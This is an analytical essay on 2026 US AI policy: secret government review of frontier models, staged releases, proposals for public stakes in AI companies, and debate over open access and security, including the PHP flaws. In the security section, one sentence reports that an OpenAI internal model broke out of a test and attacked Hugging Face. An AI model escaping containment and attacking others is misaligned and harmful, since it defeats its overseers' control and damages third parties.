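The June order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August the White House said the framework was complete but declined to reveal its contents. The framework was not classified, and policymakers had expected to see it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. On 4 August officials showed the final text to a larger group of companies, but did not let anyone scan or photograph it.

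Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on that meeting. According to their account in Axios's *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During the 30-day review by officials from several agencies, the developer would have to limit its own employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. The framework leaves out open-weight models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release.

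A month later, companies were relying on memory for what they had agreed to. One person told Axios that the government was in effect telling developers they would know when they were making a frontier model (*Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026).

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published its tests, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and attackers would learn which abilities worried the agency most. But publishing the names of the reviewing offices, the grounds for extending a delay or the method for choosing trusted partners would be much less risky.

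Keeping the review framework secret also helps the companies that officials invite to meetings. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears that other developers would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reported in September that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published. Five Democratic senators had already asked the White House for its criteria and questioned the basis for the Fable directive, according to Gao's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026), written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

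In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "critical" for cyber risk, meaning that it may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI had slowed the release to do more safety testing. OpenAI reserved the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of testers and gave selected organisations access to the rest a few days before ordinary paying customers. Staged release had been an exception when Anthropic used it in April, but it was becoming normal for models of this kind.

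Intelligence and defence officials also gained a larger role. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, is to build a system through which AI companies report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's leaders warned that delays in reporting "will not be tolerated", but they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Clayton may also let the industry set safety standards through its own organisation, as Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

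### How temporary controls accumulate

In *Locked Down*, written just after the White House withheld the framework, Leicht argues that these episodes follow a pattern. Officials react to an alarming event with a severe measure. Companies and commentators protest, and officials partly retreat but keep some of the new control. Each remaining control looks like a sensible answer to one problem, such as misuse, distillation or theft, so few people oppose the controls as a whole.

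In this account, the government does not need new laws. Officials tell developers that they want to be involved in decisions affecting security, and developers agree because they fear something worse or are worried about their own models. Early access then gives officials opportunities to intervene, since an agency that sees a model a month before anyone else will probably find something that concerns it. The agency can delay the model without banning it by taking longer over the tests or waiting a few days to return a call. Leicht expects that cloud companies will eventually have to ask the government before hosting a model, and developers before releasing one.

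The events of 2026 partly fit this account, as the table shows.

| Episode | How officials retreated | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | They cut the review period from 90 days in the draft to 30 | The NSA's power to decide, by a classified test, which models are covered |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | They lifted the export controls after 18 days | Anthropic's promises of early access, staff and computing power |
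| GPT-5.6 | They accepted a public launch after a 13-day preview | A precedent for limiting a model before its launch |
| August framework | They left out open-weight models | Unpublished terms for reviewing closed models |

Some control remained after each retreat, but the retreats were large. Most of what survived is voluntary, and the later measures were milder than the Fable directive. Leicht wrote that no sane developer would simply release a frontier model again. Companies now consult the government first, but GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra all reached the public between September and November. The ratchet he describes should produce longer delays or a growing set of abilities that the public never gets, and eight months is too short to tell whether it will.

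Leicht has also changed his position. In 2025 he warned that confident predictions of securitisation could help bring it about, but he now writes that "this will happen". He has more evidence than the forecasters he criticised had, but his earlier warning also applies to his own prediction.

Leicht's most important claim is that AI could make such controls last. He notes that states have repeatedly taken control of powerful technologies, from tanks to supercomputers. He treats the encryption disputes of the 1990s as one of the few exceptions, because encryption was so hard to contain. AI depends on data centres, large investments and the government's goodwill, which give officials ways to control it. A government with the best AI could also use it to watch for unauthorised development, track advanced chips and speed up its own research, so that everyone else fell further behind even as AI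 got cheaper to build.

This is convincing for closed American models, whose developers need chips, electricity and customers in the United States, but less so for weights that anyone can copy. The US government can restrict chip exports and discourage American cloud companies from hosting Chinese models, but it cannot make a Chinese developer such as Moonshot ask permission to publish. A lasting lockdown would therefore require the United States to get much further ahead than it is now, or China to impose similar limits. None of the officials' actions in 2026 depended on using AI to stop others from developing it.

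### The security case

The government had real dangers to consider. Over the summer, OpenAI disclosed that one of its internal models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. Anthropic says its Mythos 5 model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. If defenders get such a model a few weeks before attackers do, they can fix flaws that would otherwise remain open, and those fixes can still protect systems after attackers get the model.

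Officials may also know about threats unknown to a company, and they can consider people who are not its customers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became involved in the June order after small banks raised concerns about cybersecurity, according to Leicht. The order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain protective tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Few of these organisations would have been on Anthropic's original list, so government involvement could widen access for some defenders.

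Leicht dislikes the prospect of a lockdown but accepts that officials are asking fair questions. A company can say that thieves probably will not steal a model soon, or that users will probably find few serious jailbreaks, but such assurances are unlikely to satisfy people responsible for national security.

These reasons support a short review, and Anthropic's own restriction of Mythos, better than they support the Fable directive. A rule based on nationality would have let an American criminal keep using Fable while cutting off a security team at a British hospital, though in practice it cut off both. If less capable models could do the same things, as Anthropic said, the directive did little to hinder attackers while depriving defenders of a useful tool for almost three weeks. The government's best defence is that it had to act before it could check the evidence. That could justify a pause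 of a few days, but it is harder to see why a full review needed 18 days.

The NSA's role is also a problem because the agency breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones. In *Cut Off*, Leicht points out that the NSA might want to learn which of its secretly held software flaws a new model could find, so that it could use them before anyone fixed them. A month of early access would give it time to do this. Nobody has shown that the NSA has delayed a model for this purpose, but outsiders would struggle to find out if it did.

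### Foreign users and demand for open-weight models

The Fable directive showed that the US government could cut off foreign users' access to an AI service overnight, even in an allied country. European leaders met Amodei and the heads of other AI companies at the G7 summit in France a few days later, but according to RUSI they did not discuss the directive. It is still unclear whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner under the August framework.

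RUSI does not object to governments examining models, but it points to European law as a better way to do it than the American approach. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office demand information from developers and evaluate their general-purpose models, and these powers are set out publicly in the law. The American threshold is classified, and the US government gets access before any other country.

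Other governments can reduce their dependence by building their own models. The European Commission has proposed measures to expand European computing capacity and AI tools, and a group of companies including BAE Systems plans what it calls Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Governments can also adapt open-weight models, which no government can switch off once a user has a copy. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America.

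RUSI expects American restrictions to strengthen both trends, which would give China more influence. This is plausible, but many of these projects began before June, and Qwen was already the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face. Demand for alternatives therefore existed before the Fable directive, and these examples do not show how much the directive added to it. Measuring its effect would require comparing downloads or government contracts before and after 12 June, while accounting for new models released in the same weeks.

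In early December, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models. If government review and early access for partners delayed the public release of every closed model by 60 days, and open-weight developers kept their present pace, that gap would fall to 33 days. A delay of more than 93 days would make an open-weight model, probably a Chinese one, the best available to most people. But open-weight developers might slow down too, since some of them train their models on the answers of closed models. Even so, longer delays would give customers more reason to switch to open-weight models.

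### How far this was enclosure

These events are the best support for the enclosure argument on access. In April a company decided who could use the strongest model. By late June the government was approving organisations for Mythos 5, and the preview of GPT-5.6 went to partners whose names OpenAI had shared with officials. In both cases the stated reason was safety, and a small group had tools that everyone else lacked. RUSI adds that being a trusted partner may be commercially valuable, which gives companies a reason to cooperate with the arrangement.

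Another claim in the enclosure argument is that outsiders cannot check or undo the resulting power. The evidence for this is mixed. Researchers and voters cannot check the framework because they are not allowed to read it. But the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 ended within weeks, through private negotiation rather than a court ruling or an act of Congress, so the outcome depended on what each company could offer. Anthropic could promise staff and computing power, which a small developer might not have been able to spare.

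In 2023, Howard and other critics feared that safety rules would outlaw the free release of model weights and protect the largest closed developers. In 2026 the government instead took its harshest action against one of those developers and left open-weight models out of its review. The public could still download, alter and share models only months behind the best, but it got the newest models later and went without some abilities that Anthropic and OpenAI reserved for selected users.

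These events also do not settle whether concentrated power is more dangerous than wide access, because neither is known to have caused a catastrophe during those months. The exemption for open-weight models offers only limited reassurance, because the framework containing it is voluntary and unpublished, and officials could change it without telling the public.

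## Public shares in AI companies and calls for nationalisation in 2026

The officials who restricted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were worried about security, while advocates of public ownership care more about sharing AI's profits and giving the public a say. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist from Vermont, and President Trump both spoke in favour of public shares in AI companies. Ownership can bring income, votes on a company's decisions or complete control of the company, and the 2026 proposals differ widely in which of these they offer.

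### Half of every large AI company

Senator Sanders, who regards AI as a product of humanity's collective knowledge, introduced his bill on 18 June. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) favours going further than Sanders and argues that executives who predict mass job losses have little ground for calling partial nationalisation unfair.

The proposed *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would impose a tax that companies pay in new shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to a public fund. Existing shareholders would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. The company would pay no cash, and the government would pay nothing for its half.

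The tax would apply to companies that earn more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, so it would cover Nvidia as well as OpenAI. Companies such as Google and Microsoft would have 90 days to separate their AI operations from their other businesses, which is very little time because the two share staff, data centres and customers.

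Congress could spend 5 per cent of the fund's value each year on direct payments, health care, education or housing. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion, so 5 per cent would be $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each US resident. The bill cites Alaska's oil fund as a model. Alaska's payments fell from $3,284 a person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, although that fund invests in many industries. Sanders's fund would start with only AI shares, so its value would fall when the AI industry's value fell.

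The bill's seven-member commission would use the fund's votes to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency. It would also choose as many directors of each company as the fund's shares allowed. The bill lets these directors pursue the commission's goals even when doing so costs the company money. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needed a majority, and it could often win votes because many small shareholders never vote. The bill would therefore provide income and, in practice, something close to control of the companies.

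How democratic this would be depends on who picks the commissioners. The president would nominate them from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and no more than four of the seven could belong to one party. If one party held the presidency and both chambers, its leaders would choose every commissioner, including those from outside the party. The president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but Trump has dismissed members of other commissions despite similar wording.

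Sanders wants the American people to be able to slow AI down. Gan's race model suggests that this works much better if all the companies slow down together, but the bill forbids the commission to coordinate the conduct of competing companies. A strict reading of that clause could prevent a joint pause. The American Action Forum worries instead that the commission would coordinate the companies anyway, because all its directors would pursue the same goals. To prevent such coordination, American law already bars one person from serving as a director of two competitors. A loose reading of the clause could let a single agency steer the whole industry.

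Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. BillTrack50 (2026), a legislation tracking site, showed that it had not moved past committee by August.

### Trump's remarks and OpenAI's offer

On 5 June Trump told reporters that the government might take shares in AI companies. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. Five days later he said he would invite 12 or 15 executives to discuss "giving back something to the public". He did not say whether people would receive shares, cash or neither.

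In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the government 5 per cent of the company. The stake was worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation, according to *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026). The talks were at an early stage, and going further might have required an act of Congress. OpenAI had raised the idea more than a year earlier, so the proposal was not simply a response to Sanders. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) describes a wider version in which every leading AI company would contribute 5 per cent to a public fund.

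OpenAI's Sam Altman met Sanders in June. Sanders told NPR, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, that Altman was "not enthusiastic" about the senator's plan. A company can favour giving the public 5 per cent of its shares while opposing a plan to give a commission half its votes.

| | Income | Votes | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Up to 5 per cent of the fund's value a year, if Congress approves | Half the votes in each company | Power to block decisions, and often to win votes |
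| OpenAI's reported offer | Any dividends or sale proceeds from a 5 per cent stake | Not reported; about 5 per cent if the shares were ordinary ones | None reported |
| Trump's remarks | A share of AI wealth, in some unspecified form | Not specified | None; he has ruled out nationalisation |

No AI developer is known to have agreed to a government stake. In July, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that the government had not raised the subject with Anthropic. In a TIME interview published on 1 October, Trump said he would not nationalise the leading laboratories. Asked why the government did not take shares in them instead, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that," according to Stan's *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

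### What 5 per cent of Anthropic is worth

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press reported that their closing price that day valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. A five per cent stake would be worth about $87.5 billion, or roughly $250 for each US resident, about a day's pay for a typical full-time worker. The government would have to sell the shares to raise the money, so it could pay this only once. The same stake would have been worth $48.25 billion in July, so the amount depends heavily on when the government sells.

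If the government kept the shares, people would receive only the dividends. A yearly dividend of 1 per cent of Anthropic's value would bring each resident about $2.50. A growing company may pay no dividend and spend the money on chips and research instead.

This also creates a problem for Sanders's larger fund. Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell its shares and would rely on dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable. Half of Anthropic would be worth $875 billion, so a 5 per cent payout would require $43.75 billion in dividends. Private shareholders would receive the same amount on their half, bringing the total to $87.5 billion a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $65 billion in August. Profitable chip makers could cover some of the gap, but the promised payments of $1,000 each could be years away.

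The example shows that a small stake in one company would do little for someone who lost a job to AI, but not that public shares are pointless. If Anthropic's value grew twentyfold, the $250 would become $5,000. The government could also spend the money on fewer people. If it divided $87.5 billion among a million displaced workers, each would get $87,500.

Taxes are another way to share the gains. Amodei has suggested paying for a basic income through taxes on AI companies or a higher tax on capital gains. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026), Schneier and Nathan Sanders prefer a tax on the energy that AI companies use, which raises money even from companies that make no profit. Shares have one advantage over an ordinary tax on profits, because their price reflects the profits that investors expect in the future. A company's founders can therefore become very rich before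 it has any profits to tax.

### Taking over whole companies

Schneier and Nathan Sanders had opposed the senator's share plan in June. In August they proposed full nationalisation of OpenAI and Anthropic, but only if investors gave up on the companies. They thought investors could do so because a new model loses most of its commercial value within months, and free models do nearly the same things. Many people would still want the companies' products even if nobody could make money from them.

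They would split each company in two. Researchers would develop models in something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. Local or regional public utilities would run the data centres and charge regulated prices, as many water suppliers do. The laboratories would carry no advertising, train only on properly licensed data, and limit the size of training runs according to their public benefit. The government would not reward the old executives and investors, and researchers' pay would move towards civil service levels.

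The proposal avoids buying the companies at boom prices, but the public would take on whatever losses had ruined them. Licensing data would add to the cost, because the laboratories might have to train new models from scratch instead of running the ones they took over. Anthropic's stock market debut suggests that investors are far from rejecting the company, so for now the proposal depends on a future crash.

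Pay is a more serious obstacle. Glenn Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure, argued in 2024 that the government cannot easily attract leading AI staff with a sense of mission and a modest salary. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood points out that the Department of Energy relies on contractors to run laboratories such as Oak Ridge. Contractors can set their own pay, so public laboratories need not follow the civil service scale. They would still have to compete with private companies for the same staff, unless the crash had also ruined those companies.

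Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who covers national security, wants to nationalise AI companies without waiting for a crash. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. He begins with an Anthropic proposal on when regulators should block a model's release, which he reads as permission for AI to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people. After some readers took the column as a call to rescue the industry, he responded on 2 November with *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), whose subtitle suggests giving the owners "$20 and bus fare".

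Confiscation would face a constitutional barrier, because the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property. Buying Anthropic at its first-day price would cost about a quarter of annual federal spending. Senator Sanders's bill calls its transfer of shares a tax, which might help it avoid the compensation requirement, but no court has ruled on such a tax. Confiscation would also hurt people who are not oligarchs, since anyone with a brokerage account can now own Anthropic shares.

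Ackerman also objects that AI companies are embedding themselves in what he calls the "Security State". Nationalisation would not by itself weaken that connection, and it would remove the independence that let Anthropic refuse the Pentagon's terms. Strong legal limits on surveillance and weapons would have to replace that independence.

### A public model beside the private ones

The government could instead build its own model and leave private companies alone. Schneier and Nathan Sanders proposed this in June 2023, when training a competitive model cost more than $100 million. Schneier's *On the Need for an AI Public Option* proposes a federal programme to train models that any business, charity or individual could build on. The government would not need to own chip factories or data centres. Buying a private model would not be enough, because the public would have no control over how the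 company trained it.

Proponents of a public model admit that it might be worse than private models and improve more slowly, since the programme would face political constraints and less competition, but they think wider access would be worth it. Nobody would have to use the public model, so a bad one would waste money without depriving anyone of a better product. However, a public model would not give the public votes in private companies or a share of their profits.

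A free public model would add less now than it would have in 2023, because anyone can already download a model only months behind the best. Many people still cannot afford the machines to run a large model, so public computing centres that ran existing open-weight models cheaply might help more people than a new public model would. A government model would still be useful where private developers had little reason to meet a need, or where citizens wanted to know exactly what went into its training.

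A public option can also create a conflict of interest. If the same agency runs the government's model and reviews private ones, it might be tempted to go easy on its own model or delay a competitor that outperforms it. Giving the two jobs to separate agencies would help, as Congress eventually did with nuclear power.

### Innovation and investment

Adam Thierer's main objection to public ownership is that it replaces competition with political decisions. In his essay for the R Street Institute, he argues that markets reveal which ideas work by letting many companies try and fail. If the state owned part of the industry, in his view, officials would decide which companies and technologies deserved support.

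This objection is weak against a 5 per cent stake without votes, because the company's managers would still make the decisions. It is much stronger against Sanders's bill. A company earning $199 million a year from AI would owe nothing, but at $201 million it would have to hand over half its shares. It might stay small or sell itself to a larger one to avoid that.

Investors would anticipate the loss. Suppose a $10 million investment in a start-up has a 5 per cent chance of becoming worth $300 million. The expected return is $15 million, so the risk may be worth taking. If the public fund would take half, the expected return falls to $7.5 million, which is less than the investment, and the investor would not invest. The tax would apply to every future company that crossed the threshold, whereas a surprise tax on existing companies would not undo research they had already paid for. It would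 also apply whenever a company issued more shares, including shares for employees.

Advocates can reply that public money has paid for much important research. Schneier and Nathan Sanders mention spaceflight, telecommunications and nuclear power. These examples show that public institutions can innovate, but most of those institutions worked alongside private companies. The examples are therefore better evidence for a public option than for taking half of private companies.

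### A regulator that owns shares

The most common objection to public stakes is that the government is supposed to restrain AI companies when they are dangerous, but as a shareholder it would lose money by doing so. If a safety review delayed a model and reduced its developer's value by $100 billion, the public would lose $5 billion with a 5 per cent stake, or $50 billion with a half share, which is nearly $150 per resident. Voters would notice that loss far more easily than a disaster that the delay had prevented.

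Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that the government would also have a reason never to let these companies fail. Sanders's bill bans using the fund for bailouts, but Congress could find the money elsewhere. Sanders's office says that if AI shares fell, the companies would bear the losses. That is true in that the public would have paid nothing for its shares, but a crash would still hurt families or schools that had come to depend on the yearly payment.

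The government already has a similar conflict of interest, because it collects 21 per cent of corporate profits in tax. If an AI company made a $50 billion profit, the tax would be $10.5 billion. A 5 per cent stake would bring in only about another $2 billion, even if the company paid out all its after-tax profit. A small stake therefore adds little to the government's financial interest in the whole industry. The bigger danger is favouritism, because a stake in particular companies, unlike a tax on all of them, rewards the government for helping those companies against their competitors.

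A shareholding could also discourage the government from regulating recklessly. It lost nothing directly when it forced Fable 5 off the market, but if it had owned half of Anthropic, it would have shared the loss. However, a stake would also discourage it from removing a model that really was dangerous.

Mike Masnick, editor of the technology blog Techdirt, thinks the stakes would mainly give the companies political protection. In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), he describes OpenAI's offer as a cut for Trump in return for leaving the company alone. Schneier and Nathan Sanders expect the companies to gain more than they lose from such deals, because a government that owns their shares will want policies that protect its investment.

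This criticism applies most strongly to private negotiations, where the president can reward a company that offers shares and punish one that refuses. A law that set the same terms for every large company would leave less room for bargaining. Sanders's bill is therefore better protected against such deals than OpenAI's offer, even though it would take a stake ten times as large.

Thierer fears that if the government held shares in AI companies, officials would also influence what chatbots say. He cites Brendan Carr, the head of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. But the government owned no part of those broadcasters, so the example shows the danger of giving officials too much discretion, which licensing can do as easily as share ownership.

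### The stakes in Intel and U.S. Steel

Thierer's warning about political interference has already come true at one company in which the government holds a stake. The administration was able to keep a U.S. Steel plant open because the company had given it a veto over plant closures and some other decisions to win approval for its merger with Nippon Steel. The government did not need a larger stake in the business to hold that veto.

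Under the terms Intel announced in August 2025, the US government invested $8.9 billion, mostly from grants it had already awarded, for just under 10 per cent of the company. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. Trump told TIME that the stake had made the government about $60 billion.

If that figure is right, the government did far better from the shares than it would have from the grants alone. But one successful investment in a rising market is weak evidence of how an AI fund would perform, and the government receives no money from the gain until it sells shares or Intel pays dividends. The gain also doesn't show that the government has stayed neutral, since a government can raise the value of its own shares by helping the company. Tariffs, contracts or export licences that favoured Intel over its competitors would be evidence of such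 help, but neither Thierer nor Masnick documents any.

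## The case for giving everyone access, and its security limits

Public shares would spread the profits of AI companies, but Mark Zuckerberg wants to spread the use of AI itself, which he thinks would make people safer as well as richer. *The Future is for Everyone*, which Meta published on 10 August 2026, is the fullest recent argument for free diffusion. It depends on the claim that defenders gain more than attackers if everyone has the same powerful AI.

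### Safety as a balance of power

Zuckerberg thinks it is impossible to build a superintelligence that reliably does what is good for humanity, though many researchers hope to. His reason is that people want incompatible things, so any single system would have to put some people's values above others'. Democracies deal with the same problem by dividing power, so that competing interests check each other. He therefore wants everyone to have superintelligence, and thinks the main danger is that a few people, companies or governments will keep it to themselves. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks that others discuss.

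He illustrates the argument with thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win cases they deserved to lose. If everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now, when one side can often afford better lawyers. One person with superhuman hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everyone had those skills, people would use them to find and repair the weaknesses in every system.

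The lawyer example works because both sides in a lawsuit know about the dispute, a judge decides between them, and the loser can usually appeal. Most attacks lack these features. A hacker chooses the victim and the moment, and the victim may not notice. Even in court, access to AI would be unequal. Alongside its free versions, Meta plans an auction in which paying customers bid for more computing power, so a landlord's AI lawyer could work far longer on a case than a tenant's.

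Zuckerberg expects the police and other defenders against crime and terrorism to have more computing power than criminals, and sometimes better models. His security argument therefore depends on defenders being ahead rather than on everyone having the same tools.

To put them ahead, Zuckerberg offers the government early access. Leading companies would hand over checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and provide engineers so that officials could repair important systems before the model was finished. This would start earlier than the 30-day review in the June executive order. He does not want it to delay the public release, because he thinks the United States could lose its lead if it lost even a month. But a checkpoint is usually less capable than the finished model, so it may miss weaknesses that the finished model will find. Early access would also give the state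 exclusive use of the most powerful tools for a time, which Zuckerberg accepts, writing that the government may need "some period of advantage in using advanced systems".

### Meta's interests and the chip controls

The marketing news site PPC Land reports that Meta earned $59.36 billion from advertising in a single quarter and notes that the word "advertising" never appears in Zuckerberg's essay. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a critical column whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, links the essay's proposals to Meta's interests. Faster approval of data centres would help Meta, which is building them. Looser rules on training data would help it against the writers and artists who are suing it, and legal protection for distillation would let it train on the answers of better models.

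Zuckerberg also wants the United States to keep its export controls on advanced chips, which slow foreign laboratories. Platformer notes that they also hold back the Chinese companies that compete with Meta's open-weight models. These controls are hard to reconcile with a future "for everyone", since a country without chips has to rent computing power from one that has them. Zuckerberg opposes restrictions on using foreign open-weight models, so Americans could still use Chinese models, but Chinese companies would have fewer chips to build them with. He defends this position as a way to preserve democratic values, but its aim is an American lead rather than a balance between countries.

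Meta's commitment to open weights has varied. In 2024, according to Fortune (2025), Zuckerberg wrote that open source would prevent power from being "concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". AI Frontiers reported that by August 2025 Meta was citing safety concerns as a reason to withhold its most capable models. Alongside the 2026 essay, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model that can run on a personal computer, and promised to publish the weights of a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2.

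A digital rights campaigner quoted in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important, but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems. A person can accept that criticism and still think wide access is safer, provided that it favours defenders.

### What decides between attack and defence

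The number of successful attacks equals the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into a country's businesses and 10 per cent succeed, causing 100 break-ins. If AI then lets them make 10,000 attempts but better defences cut the success rate to 0.5 per cent, break-ins fall to 50 and Zuckerberg is right. If the success rate falls only to 2 per cent, break-ins rise to 200.

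The security risk of giving everyone access depends largely on how quickly defenders can repair a weakness. An attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to write a repair, check that it breaks nothing else and install it. If both sides learn of a flaw on the same day, and the attack takes 5 days to prepare while the repair takes 60, systems are exposed for 55 days. Telling defenders 30 days before attackers find out cuts the exposure to 25 days.

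Security also depends on whether one careless person can endanger others. A bank can protect its own servers by repairing them, whatever other firms do, but a hospital that shares its data with 50 suppliers needs all of them to repair theirs. If each supplier has a 98 per cent chance of making the repair in time, the chance that all 50 do so is 36 per cent.

The harm from a single successful attack matters most. If each break-in costs $1 million, preventing half of them halves the loss, and insurers can spread the rest. But if each attack could kill millions, preventing half would still leave an unbearable number.

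### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Zuckerberg's argument should work best for software, which people can fix and copy easily. PHP is a free programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let a stranger run programs on someone else's web server.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes the slow repair of one security flaw. A developer saw the first signs of it in 2024, but nobody knew how to exploit it, every possible repair had drawbacks, and a small team that decided by consensus repeatedly started and stopped work. On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported a working attack, found during an audit that OpenAI had funded. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day, and Google's security company Wiz reported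 it on 24 August. The repair then became the top priority of the foundation's security staff, but still took 71 days.

Publicly available AI was apparently enough to find the flaw. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and said it had needed only generally available models. Calif thought that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. Krazit (2026) reports in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the OpenAI programme behind the audit also offered projects access to restricted security models. Calif's discovery is good evidence for wide access, because researchers outside the leading AI companies found a serious flaw with a tool that many people could use, although those people could include criminals.

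Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the repair was ready, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Details of the flaws then leaked on 20 October, and British and EU security agencies advised organisations to take systems offline.

The expected wave of attacks did not come. In *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), CrowdSec counted 1,187 internet addresses that sent attack requests in the first five days, half of them only once, and knew of no publicly confirmed victims. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) was still asking in December whether October had been a real emergency or an overreaction. The lack of mass attacks cannot settle this, because either a successful response or a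 false alarm could explain it.

Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, gives the response much of the credit but also thinks the internet was lucky, since the flaws were hard to exploit. For about ten weeks, only a limited group knew about the working attack, and the biggest web hosts were to get the fix before everyone else. Wide access to AI helped people find the flaw, but restricting who knew about it protected users while the maintainers worked on it. If Calif had published everything on 11 August, attackers would have had 71 days to use it.

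AI also seems to have sped up finding flaws more than fixing them. PHP's security team uses AI to check and group reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every fix. Between 1 July and 21 October, the team published 15 flaws and dealt with more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The project has only one full-time employee, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*.

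Installing the repair everywhere may be harder than writing it. Modat's *Leaked Critical PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026) counted 4.4 million PHP services on the internet the day before the repair was released. Of those whose version Modat could identify, about 79 per cent ran one that the PHP project no longer supports. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* confirms that versions 8.1 and older get no official repair, although some operating-system suppliers repair old versions themselves. Access to a superintelligent security expert does little to protect a server that nobody maintains. Zuckerberg expects AI eventually to make most of the world's code verifiably secure, but someone would still have to install that code on the old machines.

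### Why pathogens are harder

Zuckerberg says biological risk calls for more humility because there are few precedents. People have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have seldom caused serious harm with them, perhaps because doing so pays less than hacking. He wants companies to keep reducing the risk in their models, and would change strategy if examples of harm began to appear.

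The small number of past attacks is weak reassurance, because few people had the necessary skill and AI might supply it. Suppose one group a decade tries to start a pandemic, with a 10 per cent chance of success. If AI raises the number of attempts to 20 a decade, and better defences cut each attempt's chance of success to 1 per cent, the chance that at least one succeeds still rises from 10 to 18 per cent.

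Responding to a new virus also takes much longer than fixing software. A finished software update can reach a million servers in a day. The first Covid vaccines were approved about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, and many countries waited much longer for supplies. AI could shorten the design stage, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute each vaccine. Meanwhile, every infected person could infect others, including people in countries that had prepared well. When Zuckerberg made a similar case for open source in 2024, the head of the campaign group Control AI told TIME that an attacker needs to get lucky only once.

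Platformer objects that Zuckerberg never explains how to handle a harm that can't be fixed by trial and error, such as an engineered pandemic. Waiting for examples of harm makes sense if the first ones are likely to be small and the company can still respond to them. Meta could add a filter to a model running on its own computers, but not to an open-weight copy on someone else's.

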